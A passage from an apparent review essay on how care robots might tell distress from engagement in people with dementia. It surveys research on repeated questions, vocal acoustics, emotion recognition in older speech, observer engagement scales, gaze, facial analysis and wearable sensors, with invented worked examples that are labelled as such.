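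Ahmed and colleagues found stronger evidence for care tailored to the individual than for giving everyone the same treatment. Other music trials in their review had good results, so even a pleasant activity can suit one group and upset another. A robot that gives the same cheerful reply to everyone who calls out is providing the uniform kind of care, which has weaker evidence behind it.

Taubenheim and Quante (2024) included drug treatments in their review, *Therapiestrategien von repetitiven Vokalisationen bei Demenz*, and found so few trials that they also had to use case reports. The 25 papers they reviewed describe improvements with antidepressants, antipsychotics, anticonvulsants and electroconvulsive therapy, often in one or two people. In the largest antidepressant study, which had no comparison group, 15 people took paroxetine and vocalised about two thirds less after three months,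 but side effects included weight gain and a worse parkinsonian tremor. Two people improved within ten days on another antidepressant, citalopram, and relapsed soon after they stopped taking it.

The other treatments in the German review include weighted blankets and recordings of the sea. Vocalising fell from an average of 3.6 minutes an hour to 1.8 with the blankets, then to 0.9 after staff removed them, though only the second fall was statistically significant. Recorded water sounds helped 9 of 13 people, but reduced their verbal agitation by just 11 per cent. Taubenheim and Quante urge caution about all these results because so few come from randomised trials. In *Effectiveness of non-pharmacological interventions for older adults with dementia*, Saito, Shimizu and Yao found small but consistent improvements in agitation and anxiety across dementia care more broadly.

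Sensory stimulation by hand cut vocalisations by 48 per cent during the treatment, but they increased again afterwards. One woman called out much less when she spent time looking after a dog, but later began grabbing at people. She may still have wanted the contact, though this is only one case.

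## Signs of distress in words and voice

To stop treating distressed talk as success, a robot has to distinguish it from engaged talk. Its microphone already picks up what a person says and how she sounds. But much of the research on agitated speech compares agitated people with quiet or calm ones, which is too easy a comparison because an excited, happy person also differs from a quiet one. A care robot needs signs that distinguish people who talk a lot because they are enjoying themselves from people who talk a lot because they are upset.

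### Detecting a repeated question

With the woman waiting for her daughter, the obvious thing to look for is a question that comes back after the robot has answered it. A simple detector could work like this:

1. Transcribe each thing she says.
2. Compare it with everything she has said in the last half hour.
3. If it is similar enough to something earlier, count it as a repetition.
4. Check whether the robot gave an answer in between, and flag the repetition if it did.

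For the comparison, the software can drop short common words such as "is" and "my". It then divides the number of words that two utterances share by the number of different words in the two together. "When is my daughter coming?" leaves *when*, *daughter* and *coming*, while "When's she coming?" leaves *when* and *coming*. They share two words out of three, so the similarity is 0.67. With the threshold at 0.5, an invented stretch of the afternoon produces these results:

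| Time | What the woman says | Highest similarity | Answer in between? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | "When is my daughter coming?" | none yet | – | No |
| 2.01 | "When is my daughter coming?" | 1.0 | No, the robot misheard her | No |
| 2.04 | "She's a nurse at the hospital." | 0 | – | No |
| 2.10 | "When's she coming?" | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.16 | "Is Anna here yet?" | 0 | – | No |
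| 2.22 | "My daughter's coming at four." | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

The check for an answer works at 2.01, when asking again is sensible. At 2.16 the detector misses the same question because none of the words match. Software that compared meanings could catch it if it had a record that Anna is the daughter. The flag at 2.22 is an unfortunate false alarm, because the woman has remembered the answer.

A man might tell the robot that he drove the number 12 bus for thirty years and laugh about a passenger who brought a goose on board. The robot responds warmly, and 20 minutes later he tells the whole story again. The detector finds a similarity close to 1 between the two tellings, with a response in between. It flags him exactly as it flagged the woman, because none of the four steps measures how either of them feels.

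Limiting the detector to questions would avoid flagging the bus driver, but it would also miss someone who says "I have to get home" every five minutes. A change from the person's usual rate of repetition might be a better sign of distress. If a woman normally asks about her daughter five times a day and today asks eleven times in an hour, she may be worried or unwell, or she may just be expecting a visit.

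### Worried words and ignored questions

A robot could also listen for worried content, such as talk of being lost, late or locked out. Word lists do this badly because people use alarming words about harmless things, which can mislead even human listeners. In *DementiaBank-Emotion*, Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026) had raters label the emotion in recordings of people describing a picture of children stealing cookies while a kitchen sink overflows. Charged words such as "robbing" a cookie jar often swayed the raters, even when the speaker's voice was flat. The researchers eventually agreed that tone should count for more than words.

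A better guide is probably whether the person's reply is relevant to the robot's last remark. The rewards for the simulated dementia robots also counted this. An engaged person can usually follow a conversation to a new topic, while a worried person keeps returning to the worry. Of the signs in a transcript, relevance seems to come closest to separating engagement from distress, though this is an inference, not a measured result.

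This measure can be wrong in both directions. The bus driver may ignore a question because he is enjoying his story too much to stop. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which older adults with Alzheimer's disease often ignored a robot's prompts, which the researchers took as a sign of confusion. If the robot asks the woman whether she is afraid that something has happened to her daughter, she may give a relevant reply about icy roads. The measure would then rate the conversation as going well even though she is more frightened than before.

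### KinVocal and DAVE

Computer scientists at the University of Virginia built early systems to detect agitated speech automatically. Salekin, Wang and Stankovic (2015), in *KinVocal*, used the microphones of a Microsoft Kinect, a sensor made for video games, to detect eight vocal behaviours from Cohen-Mansfield's agitation inventory. Their software recognises crying, laughing and screaming from the sound alone, and cursing, negativism and repetitive sentences from a transcript. It uses both to recognise requests for help and sexual advances.

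Both words and voice can matter when software tries to recognize a request for help. If it used only words, it would mistake a story about helping a child for a request. It would also miss many requests if it used only sound, since people ask for help in tones ranging from submissive to domineering.

| Event | KinVocal's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking for help | 86.6% |
| Verbal sexual advances | 89.2% |
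| Cursing | 95.6% |
| Laughing, crying and screaming | above 96% |

These figures come from YouTube videos, films, controlled experiments and recordings in homes. The researchers had not yet tried the system on people with dementia. A resident moaning behind a closed door is harder to detect than a film actor's scream, which is performed to be recognized. The two-page account gives no separate figure for repetitive sentences, the event most relevant to a companion robot.

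KinVocal also counts laughter as agitation. The inventory reasonably lists odd laughter among strange noises, but a detector that responds to any laughter would also record the bus driver's happy laughter as a symptom.

Salekin, Wang and colleagues (2017) built the successor system, *DAVE*, to detect requests for help, sexual advances, questions, cursing and repetitive sentences. To detect repetitive sentences, they adapted sequential pattern mining, a method that searches for items that recur in the same order. They tested the system on audio clips from 34 people with dementia, as well as films, YouTube clips, online collections, controlled recordings and healthy people at home. They report high accuracy for all five events. The clips from people with dementia make this better evidence than KinVocal's, though the evaluation still relied partly on films and healthy speakers.

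High accuracy here means that the software correctly identified a question or a curse, not that it determined whether the speaker was distressed. A nurse might well want a record of every question from a resident who asks the same thing all day, but a man who is curious about the robot asks questions too.

### Pitch, loudness, roughness and pauses

Acoustic measures describe the sound of a voice and do not need a transcript.

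| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Pitch | How many times a second the vocal folds open and close, in hertz |
| Loudness | How strong the sound is |
| Jitter | Small irregularities in timing from one vibration to the next |
| Shimmer | Small irregularities in strength from one vibration to the next |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | How much of the sound is clear tone and how much is noise |
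| Speech rate and pauses | How fast the person speaks, and how long the silences last |

A voice with high jitter or shimmer, or with a low harmonics-to-noise ratio, tends to sound rough.

Some of the most detailed measurements of distressed voices come from acted recordings. In *Human roars communicate upper-body strength more effectively than do screams*, Raine, Pisanski and colleagues (2019) recorded 61 drama and acting students with an average age of about 23. The students imagined that someone was attacking them, begged for mercy in a set sentence, and then screamed. They also imagined attacking someone, made a threat, and then roared. A statistical model using the acoustic measures sorted 79.9 per cent of the recordings into the correct one of these four types, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

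The men's screams averaged 467 hertz in pitch, but their pleading averaged 289, a little lower than their threats at 312. Pleading was also the quietest of the four types of voice. A robot that relied on a loud, high voice to detect distress would therefore catch the screams but miss the pleading. The two distressed types had a clearer tone than the aggressive ones, so roughness may point to anger more than fear. The students recorded no happy or neutral speech, so it is unclear whether a robot could use any of these measures to tell fear from delight.

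Loudness looks like an especially unreliable sign of distress. Jeong and colleagues found that the speakers with Alzheimer's disease in their study were louder when making joyful and surprised remarks than neutral and sad ones. The raters' guidelines describe both joy and fear as loud and varied in pitch, with fear being faster. Only two remarks in the Alzheimer's group were labeled "fear", too few to check that description.

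Psychologists separate *arousal*, how activated a person is, from *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant the state feels. Loudness seems to track arousal, so it can help a care robot tell an agitated person from a listless one, but the robot also needs to detect valence.

Pain sounds pose a similar problem. Icht, Wiznitser Ressis-tal and Lotan (2021), in *Can the Vocal Expression of Intellectually Disabled Individuals Be Used*, compared the sounds nine young adults made during nappy changes with those they made at rest. All nine had severe or profound intellectual disabilities and could not speak, and each had a dislocated hip that made the changes painful. In pain, they made more separate bursts of sound (4.1 on average, against 2.7), and shimmer rose from 11.2 to 14.4 per cent. Pitch and jitter also rose, but not significantly.

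The shimmer result only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and with nine measures in the comparison it could easily be chance. A nappy change also differs from rest in other ways, since a carer is present and moving the person. Still, the bursts fit earlier reports, cited by Icht and colleagues, that people in late-stage dementia typically make intense, repetitive sounds when they are in pain. A robot might call a nurse when it detects such bursts, but they would not help it judge a conversation, because nobody compared them with cheerful sounds.

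Anxious people may pause more when they speak, rather than talk without stopping, according to a small study. In *Mapping Associations Between the Severity of Neuropsychiatric Symptoms and Automatically Extracted Free‐Speech*, Alexopoulou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 74 people, some healthy and some with mild or self-reported cognitive problems, to describe a positive event in their lives. Those with higher anxiety scores tended to spend more time in pauses. None of the study's associations survived correction for the number of comparisons, so this one may be due to chance. Long pauses also have other explanations. In the Co-STAR study, people who completed fewer sessions took longer to start speaking, and people pause when searching for a word, whatever their mood.

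### What age and dementia do to a voice

A trembling voice may be a sign of fear or just of old age. *Affordable Audio Hardware and Artificial Intelligence Can Transform the Dementia Care Pipeline* (2025) describes an audio monitoring system in the home of a Greek couple with dementia, a woman of 87 and a man of 90. It lists many changes that alter the usual voice measures. Older voices can be breathy or shaky, women's pitch falls with age, and speech slows down. Dentures and a dry mouth blur consonants, and dementia adds hesitations and false starts. Greek also has more pitch variation than English, so some software might mistake ordinary Greek speech for excitement.

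Cognitive decline may also affect vocal roughness. *The Human Voice as a Digital Health Solution Leveraging Artificial Intelligence* describes research on cognitive change over ten years in people aged 42 to 92. Jitter was higher in those whose memory, verbal fluency and attention switching had declined more. A robot that treated jitter as a sign of distress could therefore rate a woman as more upset each year even if only her memory had worsened.

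Dementia may also hide emotion. When healthy speakers in the picture-description recordings sounded sad, their pitch fell by an average of 3.45 semitones, which would lower a 200-hertz voice to about 164 hertz. When speakers with Alzheimer's disease sounded sad, their pitch barely changed, rising by 0.11 semitones. Jeong and colleagues call this "acoustic flattening" and warn that the finding rests on 5 sad remarks from healthy speakers and 15 from speakers with Alzheimer's. If the finding holds up, following their own rule of trusting tone over words would mean missing some people who are sad.

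Laughter is also an unreliable sign of enjoyment. People with Alzheimer's disease sometimes laughed to save face when they couldn't find a word. The raters also heard a "helpless" laugh in sympathetic remarks, such as one about the "poor mother" in the picture, and labelled it sadness. Software trained on healthy speakers might count all of this laughter as joy, and a robot that used laughter as proof of engagement would then count questions that embarrass people as successes.

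One remedy is to compare each person's speech with their usual speech. The experienced raters did this by listening for changes from a speaker's typical pattern, and a robot could do it by storing a resident's usual pitch, loudness and speed. The robot would then not treat a naturally loud man as agitated. But it still could not tell his joy from his anger, and if a woman is anxious on most days, it would treat her anxious speech as normal.

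### Emotion recognition in older people's speech

Speech emotion recognition software is trained on recordings that people have labelled, and few of those recordings contain older voices. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites research by Park and colleagues, who found people aged 65 or over in only 5 of 92 datasets.

Researchers in South Korea collected more suitable recordings from Hyodol, the talking doll used in welfare programmes there. Kim, Yi and Won (2024), in *Speech Emotion Recognition in People at High Risk of Dementia*, used recordings of 133 older people who lived alone and answered the doll's questions about their day. Some had dementia, but the researchers did not know who. Three graduate students transcribed the recordings and labelled the emotions. The researchers then trained software on the labels, with these results on test recordings:

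| What the software had to recognise | What it used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, negative or neutral | Voice | 64.7% |
| Positive, negative or neutral | Text | 79.8% |
| Six emotions | Voice | 51.4% |
| Six emotions | Text first, then voice | 69.3% |

This is much closer to what a care robot needs than a comparison between screaming and silence, because every recording contains someone talking to a robot. One of the six emotions was "interested". When the best version of the software chose that label, it was right about 84 per cent of the time, but it found only 67 per cent of the interested recordings, so a robot using it would miss about a third of the people who were interested.

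The software had no separate category for anxiety, although the students had labelled 287 recordings as showing anxiety, worry or nervousness. The text results also depended on human transcripts, and Kim and colleagues had discarded more than a third of about 11,000 recordings for poor sound, often caused by a television or radio. A robot in a lounge also has to process speech recorded in such conditions.

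The labels are uncertain. Jeong and colleagues measured agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.31 after the raters had trained together. The Korean students reached 0.70 for their first, more detailed labels, which they settled partly through discussion. In both studies, listeners decided what emotion they heard, and nobody could check with the speakers.

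The system in the Greek couple's home used a model that sorts speech into angry, happy, sad and neutral. Because older people with dementia express emotion less vividly, the researchers merged "angry" and "happy" into *agitated*, and "sad" and "neutral" into *neutral*. The merged categories separate high arousal from low, but no longer separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. If the model gives a moment of laughter a 60 per cent chance of being happy and a 5 per cent chance of being angry, the system adds these and registers a 65 per cent chance of agitation.

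It then divides each 15-second recording into 27 overlapping two-second windows, with a new one starting every half second. If at least a fifth of the windows count as agitated, so does the whole recording. Six windows are enough, and six in a row cover four and a half seconds, so one hearty laugh from the bus driver could make a recording count as agitated. A recording of a woman crying softly would probably count as neutral.

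The system agreed with the labels on 91 per cent of 44 recordings, half of them agitated and half neutral. The researchers and carers had picked these recordings by listening for clear cases, and the researchers do not present the result as a clinical measure. Agitation was also rare in this home. If 20 in every 1,000 recordings contained agitation, and the system were right 91 per cent of the time on both agitated and neutral recordings, it would catch 18 of the 20 but also flag 88 neutral ones. Only about one alarm in six would be correct.

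The study plan *Establishing the Foundations of Emotional Intelligence in Care Companion Robots* proposes adding vocal and verbal data to video and other sensor data to detect agitation in people with moderate to severe dementia. *A new approach to dementia care* reports on a project whose software examines vocal tone and "speech frequency" as possible signs of agitation. If "speech frequency" means how often a person speaks, the project treats frequent talk as a possible warning sign, while other engineers reward robots for getting people to talk often.

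### When the transcript is wrong

Software needs a transcript to detect repetition, worry and relevance. Engineers measure the transcript's quality by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. If software hears "When is my daughter coming?" as "Where is my doctor coming?", two of the five words are wrong, a rate of 40 per cent. The repetition detector would then compare *where*, *doctor* and *coming* with *when*, *daughter* and *coming*. The similarity would be only 0.2, so the detector would miss the repeated question.

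Whisper large-v3, a widely used speech recogniser, consistently had a word error rate above 90 per cent for the Greek couple. The same software transcribed healthy older people well, so age alone doesn't explain the failure. *Affordable Audio Hardware and Artificial Intelligence Can Transform the Dementia Care Pipeline* attributes the errors to a combination of the couple's unclear and broken speech, echoes, the television and a shortage of informal Greek in the software's training data. Cutting the audio into short clips removed context and made the transcripts worse. The rate comes from two people, and the researchers note that accuracy varies between individuals and stages of dementia. They suggest adapting recognisers to older speakers, which would require many hours of recordings with accurate transcripts and the speakers' consent.

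Errors can also make an engaged person look distressed. If the software transcribes "She's a nurse" as "She's worse", a relevant answer will seem irrelevant and worried. The software could also attribute a carer's question to the resident. In the Greek home, software learned to recognise six familiar voices from about 20 short recordings of each. Recognising speakers would be harder in a lounge with visitors and changing staff.

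*Motif discovery in speech* describes a device that records speech through vibrations in the bones of the head, and a method that looks for repeated stretches of sound without transcribing them. With careful tuning, the method could find repetitions that the researchers had planted in recordings. People with Alzheimer's disease tested the device at home, found it acceptable and produced usable recordings. The method might detect a question that someone keeps asking in nearly the same words and tone, but it would also detect a favourite sentence that someone likes to repeat.

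The mere presence of speech can be informative at certain hours. The Greek system detected conversation between midnight and seven in the morning, when everyone had assumed the couple were asleep. They were getting up and talking after the carers left, which explained why they were exhausted during the day, and a doctor adjusted their medication.

### Language models as judges

A language model can use context that a word list or repetition detector ignores. It might recognise that the bus driver is telling a favourite story and that a woman who keeps saying she must get home is worried. The Greek researchers tried something close to the second case, because the wife often insisted that she had to return to the house where she lived when she was young, although she had been in her current home for more than 30 years. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.1 the transcripts of 50 conversations, 10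 of which contained delusions, and a short family history so that it could look for contradictions.

The researchers regard the result as evidence that such reasoning is possible, not as an estimate of accuracy. Whisper's transcripts were useless, so people prepared them by hand and marked who was speaking and whether the speaker was agitated. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model could have recognised agitation without being told.

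In Zhao and colleagues' demonstration, GPT-5 occasionally mistook difficulty in elaborating for confusion. It did so when a patient looking at a photograph of Glacier Bay in Alaska struggled to describe the colour of the sky. The researchers think the model favours interpretations that keep the current topic going, and that this makes the conversation smoother but the patient's states slightly harder to tell apart.

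They noticed the habit by reading the dialogue and did not measure how often it occurred. It could matter a good deal for a robot that learns from such judgements. Under their reward, judging a clear-headed patient to be confused lowers the score for a turn by 4.5 points. A turn in which a contented woman can't find the word "turquoise" would then look like a failure, and the robot might start explaining a photograph that she already understands.

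A model that works from a transcript also cannot use tone. An older woman talking to the Hyodol doll said "I feel better" in a subdued voice, and the students who labelled the recordings gave her voice priority over her words. The transcript alone would suggest that she felt better. Models that take sound as input could also use her tone, but developers would first have to test them on people who sound like her.

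## Signs of distress and engagement in face, gaze and movement

A robot with a camera could also use what the woman waiting for her daughter does while she talks, such as whether she looks at the robot or the door. To test software that interprets these signs, engineers need to compare its results with another judgement, which in dementia research usually comes from trained observers. *Assessing engagement in people living with dementia* (Sakalidis, Ackah and colleagues, 2025) found 21 measures of engagement, 19 of which relied on observers watching people live or on video. If the observers are unsure what a sign means, their ratings can't show whether the software has interpreted it correctly.

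### How observers rate engagement and mood

*Engagement in persons with dementia* (Cohen-Mansfield, Dakheel-Ali and Marx, 2009) presented the Observational Measurement of Engagement (OME) with a sample of 193 nursing home residents in Maryland. *Are Dementia Patient's Engagement Using Tailored Stimuli the Same?* (Leone, Deudon and colleagues, 2012) used it with 40 residents in France. The observer starts a timer when the person receives an object and stops it after 15 minutes, or once the person has paid no attention for 30 seconds. The observer also rates attention on four levels and attitude on seven, from very negative to very positive. Leone and colleagues cite a figure of 0.78 for agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect.

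Under the OME, talking about the object counts as attention, and excitement in the voice counts towards attitude. This works well for a photograph album. But if the object is a robot that will discuss anything, a rater might count almost any remark to it as attention, including "When is my daughter coming?" Only the attitude rating could then show that the person asking was unhappy.

Jones and colleagues developed a video coding scheme for research on social robots. *Assessing engagement in people with dementia* lists its six dimensions: emotional, verbal, visual, behavioural and collective engagement, and signs of agitation. Collective engagement means using the robot to involve other people. Raters code talk as positive towards the robot, positive towards the person running the session, negative, or absent.

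Raters judge agitation separately, using Cohen-Mansfield's agitation inventory. Because the inventory includes repeated questions, a rater could code the woman's questions as both verbal engagement and agitation, which is a big improvement on a timer. The scheme still leaves room for judgement. *Assessing the Impact of an Original Soft Communicative Robot* reports that three researchers used a Japanese version to code three-minute sessions with a soft talking robot called Mon-chan, and resolved their disagreements through pilot recordings and discussion.

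The 10-item *Engagement of a Person with Dementia Scale* grew out of this video coding work and was tested on 131 videos of people with the robotic seal Paro. It too has separate positive and negative items for talk. Raters say how far they agree that the person showed each kind of engagement. Feng, Barakova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effects of the Level of Interactivity of a Social Robot* that the scale's emotion items don't record how often a feeling appeared or how long it lasted.

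The Observed Emotion Rating Scale (OERS) does record duration. It covers pleasure, general alertness, anger, anxiety or fear, and sadness. According to *The usability and feasibility validation of the social robot MINI*, raters get a list of signs and a drawing of a face for each one. They watch for ten minutes and score the time for which they can see the emotion. *An Immersive Virtual Reality Room to Enhance Positive Affect and Engagement*, which describes the scale as highly reliable, gives these cut-offs:

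| Score | Time visible in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 2 | Less than 16 seconds |
| 3 | 16 to 59 seconds |
| 4 | 1 to 5 minutes |
| 5 | More than 5 minutes |

The OERS has no item for talk, so a silent person can score as highly for pleasure as a talkative one. Researchers class general alertness as a positive emotion, but a frightened person can also be very alert. A woman who watched the door anxiously for six minutes could score 5 for both alertness and anxiety.

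Some researchers combine talk with another sign of engagement. In *Connecting the person with dementia and family*, a study of video calls through a robot, raters counted residents as engaged only while they were both visually alert and taking part in the conversation. This excludes people who talk while ignoring the screen, but it also excludes silent listeners. Residents would still be counted as engaged if they addressed an anxious question to the screen.

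Even professionals can disagree about how engaged a person with dementia is. In *Development of the Video Analysis Scale of Engagement (VASE)*, 37 volunteers watched videos of people with advanced dementia during music activities and rated their engagement moment by moment. Agreement was high across professionals and non-professionals together, but mixed among the professionals alone.

### Gaze and posture

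In the most detailed study of gaze and posture, *Understanding Engagement in Dementia Through Behavior*, Perugia, van Berkel and colleagues (2018) filmed 14 people with mild to moderate dementia as they played board games in pairs or played with Pleo, a robotic dinosaur. The researchers excluded speech because many people with dementia lose their language skills, and they wanted a method that would still work for those people. Raters coded where each person's head, torso and hands were directed, and whether the movement expressed positive or negative feeling. Agreement between two raters (kappa) was 0.78 for the games and 0.74 for the robot.

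Agreement was much lower for some of the signs a care robot would need. During robot play, kappa was 0.70 for looking at the robot but only 0.46 for looking away from all the people and objects in the activity, which would include looking at the door. Perugia and colleagues suggest this was because some participants hardly ever looked away while others did so for up to 16 per cent of the session.

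The engagement score for gaze was the percentage of time spent looking at the game or partner minus the percentage spent looking elsewhere. Someone who looked at the robot for 80 per cent of a session and the door for 20 per cent would score 80 − 20 = 60, on a scale from −100 to 100. The score would be the same whether they were looking forward to a visitor or dreading one. Looking at the staff member who ran the session also counted as disengagement, which makes sense during a board game but makes less sense when a resident wants help.

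Steady gaze at a robot suggests attention, but people can attend to something without enjoying it. In Tanner and colleagues' group sessions with NAO, gaze averaged 4.65 out of 5, well above the score for visible positive feeling. Feng and colleagues showed 16 people with dementia a flock of sheep on a large screen. Those who also had a robotic sheep that moved and bleated showed more visual engagement than those with the screen alone, but OERS scores did not differ significantly. An anxious person may look steadily at a robot because they are waiting for it to answer.

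Leaning in usually suggests more interest than just looking. In Perugia and colleagues' videos, people typically turned their head to the game, then leaned towards it, then reached out. They leaned back when staff took the game away, so leaning back may only mean that the activity has finished. It can also mean that the person is tired or has a sore back. Someone who is hard of hearing may lean in just to catch the words.

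People also vary widely in how much they lean or reach. In the robot sessions used to check agreement, they spent from 7 to 100 per cent of the time leaning or reaching towards Pleo or the activity. As with voices, a robot would have to compare each person with her own usual pattern, and it might not see changes in posture very well. One rater found these changes hard to score because the front camera flattened the picture. The researchers recommend adding a camera on each side, but a robot on a table normally has only the front view.

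### Smiles, frowns and facial analysis

A smile is good evidence of pleasure, although people with dementia also laugh to cover embarrassment. The lack of a smile is much weaker evidence that someone feels no pleasure. Rouaix, Retru-Chavastel and colleagues (2017), in *Affective and Engagement Issues in the Conception and Assessment*, observed nine hospital patients with dementia in exercise and conversation sessions, some of which used the robot NAO. In the robot sessions, the patients took an active part for 81 per cent of the time but showed obvious pleasure for only 13 per cent. For most of the rest they looked calm and neutral. The researchers recorded this as "at ease", a category they had added to their scale because people with dementia often show little emotion in their faces.

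Smiling also depends on the activity. Perugia and colleagues rarely saw emotional expressions during the board games, and most of those came after people had finished a game. With Pleo, people often smiled, stroked the robot and hugged it. A robot that set a puzzle and looked for smiles could misclassify an absorbed person as bored.

Frowning can be a sign of pain or worry. It is on the discomfort scale that Pelletier and Landreville used, along with a sad or frightened face, a tense body and fidgeting. But people also frown when they concentrate, so the same expression could come from a sore hip or from trying to understand a difficult proverb.

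In *Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia*, Otaka, Osawa and colleagues (2024) tried FaceReader, a commercial facial analysis program, on 29 residents of two Japanese nursing homes. Their average age was 88.7, and 27 were women. A familiar staff member showed each resident three robots: a humanoid, a talking soft toy and a cat. The resident first saw the robot, then heard it, then could touch and hold it, for about 30 seconds each. FaceReader scored the intensity of six emotions and a neutral expression from 0 to 1 throughout. After each robot, residents rated the same six emotions on a five-point scale.

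"Happy" had the highest average of the six emotions in both the software's scores and the residents' own ratings. Its median intensity was 0.10 when residents saw the robot, 0.10 when they also heard it and 0.21 when they could touch it. The increase with touch was significant for the soft toy and the cat but not for the humanoid. Novelty may have contributed, since nobody spent more than about a minute and a half with any robot.

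These averages are encouraging, but a care robot needs to know how one person feels at one moment. The software's scores and the residents' ratings corresponded only weakly:

| Emotion | Correlation between software and self-report |
|---|---|
| Surprised | 0.29 |
| Happy | 0.21 |
| Sad | 0.14 |
| Disgusted | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Angry | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Scared | 0.05 (not significant) |

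A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlations are weakest for anger and fear, which matter most for detecting distress. These results don't prove that the software was wrong. Residents reported little fear or anger, which makes a relationship hard to find, and they had to sum up their feelings afterwards, which is difficult for someone with dementia. Otaka and colleagues think the software may have detected happiness that the residents' ratings did not show. They did not compare its scores with trained observers' ratings, which might have helped decide between these explanations.

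After the researchers excluded one unusable clip and one resident whose expressions the software could not detect, it could analyse 81.4 per cent of the remaining video frames. They had filmed in quiet places, with one camera aimed at the face and a backup camera. A robot in a lounge would probably lose more frames. When the woman turns to look at the door, her face also turns away from the camera, so the missing frames could include many of her most anxious moments.

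Before the sessions, the researchers recorded each resident's resting face so that the software could correct for wrinkles and lighting. The correction depends on the person being calm during the recording. If a robot recorded the woman's resting face while she was already worried, it might treat her worried expression as neutral.

Talking may cause errors. Otaka and colleagues warn that the software can confuse negative emotions with one another, especially when the lips or jaw move. The residents in their study were mainly looking, listening and touching, whereas a conversational robot would analyse the faces of people who were speaking.

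### Pacing and watching in Dutch nursing homes

People can also be interested in something without joining in. In *Response Facilitation in Dementia Care*, Hammink, Moor and Mohammadi (2026) studied whether 21 residents with moderate to advanced dementia in four Dutch nursing homes would respond when they saw other people doing something enjoyable, such as reading a newspaper, planting bulbs or playing a ball game. The study did not involve a robot. Two observers rated mood and agitation, and some residents wore sensors that measured heart rate, skin conductance and temperature.

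| What the resident could watch | Occasions | Visible responses | Sensor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| One person with a carer or volunteer | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| A group | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Group activities produced the most responses per activity. They also tended to last longer, up to two hours compared with at most 40 minutes for other activities, so residents had more time to respond. Staff sometimes drew residents in directly. A resident called Elise showed no reaction to a table game until someone rolled the ball to her. She missed it, laughed, and from then on followed the game with obvious enthusiasm.

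Visible behaviour and sensor readings often disagreed, especially when residents watched one person with a carer. Only two of the four visible responses there came with a change in the readings. Hammink and colleagues conclude that observers can miss engagement, and describe several residents whose behaviour was misleading:

- Daisy walked up and down the corridor a great deal, which could look like agitation. As she passed the living room and looked in at the activities, her readings suggested that she was relaxed and amused.
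- Frank wandered around a proverb game, tidying cushions and muttering to himself, and looked anxious. Then he called out the correct answer to an obscure question.
- Eleanor called card-making stupid and refused to join in. She had just picked up the materials to look at them, and her readings suggested amusement before and during the refusal.
- Charlotte looked around the room several times. Her readings suggested concentration when she watched people interacting, and contentment or amusement at other times.

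Frank's case is the most convincing because his answer shows that he had been following the game, whatever the sensors recorded. It doesn't show that he was calm, since he could have been anxious and still known the proverb. For Daisy and Eleanor, the evidence of enjoyment rests mainly on the researchers' interpretation of the readings, which could be wrong. The researchers also chose these cases partly to illustrate disagreement, and they had sensor data for only 15 of the 21 residents.

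Even so, a robot that treated all pacing as distress would risk interrupting people like Daisy. Pacing is more worrying if it is new for that person or if they keep trying a locked door.

Handling an object usually suggests interest, and the OME counts it as attention even when the person is looking away. In the Dutch homes, a man called Edward spent 15 minutes bent over a newspaper with his nose almost touching it, and the observers couldn't tell whether he was reading or dozing.

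### A fluent speaker who pulls at her sleeve

Suppose the woman waiting for her daughter talks to the robot for ten minutes about her daughter's work as a nurse. She speaks fluently, her face is neutral, and she looks at the robot for eight of the ten minutes and at the door for the other two. For three minutes in all, she pulls at her sleeve. The methods observers use would treat this differently:

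| Method | Her talk and gaze | Her hands |
|---|---|---|
| OME | High attention | No separate item, though a rater might lower the attitude score |
| Jones and colleagues' video coding | Positive verbal and visual engagement | Agitation, if the raters judge it to be so |
| OERS | 5 for general alertness | 4 for anxiety, or 1 if the rater takes it for a habit |
| Perugia and colleagues' coding | 60 for gaze; talk does not count | Pulling at clothes does not count |
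| Discomfort scale | No sign of discomfort | Fidgeting |

Perugia and colleagues left out adjusting clothes because their participants sometimes did it when fidgety and sometimes when uncomfortable. Hand-wringing is less ambiguous, but it can also come from cold or aching hands. The Menorah Park Engagement Scale, another common instrument, lists hand-wringing as "self-engagement", meaning that the person is occupied with herself and not the activity.

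Some invented figures show how much weight each sign deserves. Suppose this woman is distressed in 30 per cent of the minutes she spends with the robot. She pulls at her sleeve in 60 per cent of her distressed minutes and 20 per cent of the others. When she pulls at it, the chance that she is distressed is

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56 per cent

If she also looks steadily at the robot in 60 per cent of her distressed minutes and 80 per cent of the others, a steady gaze lowers the chance that she is distressed only to 49 per cent. This assumes that her gaze and her hands vary independently within each state. If she talks just as fluently in both states, her talk does not change the chance, however much she says.

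The result depends heavily on her habits. If she pulls at her sleeve half the time whatever her mood, the chance of distress falls to 24 per cent. A designer would need observers to rate this woman on good and bad days, and couldn't take these figures from other residents.

When a woman with dementia keeps pulling at her sleeve, a carer could learn more by noting when the pulling starts and stops. If it starts each time she mentions her daughter and stops when she talks about her garden, worry is a likely cause. If it carries on through lunch and a favourite television programme, the carer might check whether the sleeve is wet or the label itches.

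## What heart rate, skin conductance and wearable sensors can show

The woman waiting for her daughter might speak fluently and keep a neutral face while her heart was pounding. A wristband could detect this, and some care products already collect such data. TPR's robot CoRoMoCo shows staff a resident's heart rate. These signals are fairly good evidence that a person is excited or upset, but poor evidence of which.

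### What a wristband measures

Research wristbands usually contain electrodes, a light sensor, a thermometer and a motion sensor. Software uses their readings to calculate four measures of the body's state.

| Measure | What the sensor detects | Usual change with arousal | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodermal activity | How easily a tiny current passes through the skin, which depends on sweat | Rises | A warm room, movement, dry skin |
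| Heart rate | Pulses of blood under the skin, picked up with light | Rises | Standing up, walking, fever |
| Heart rate variability | Differences in the gaps between heartbeats | Falls | Breathing, age, an irregular heart rhythm |
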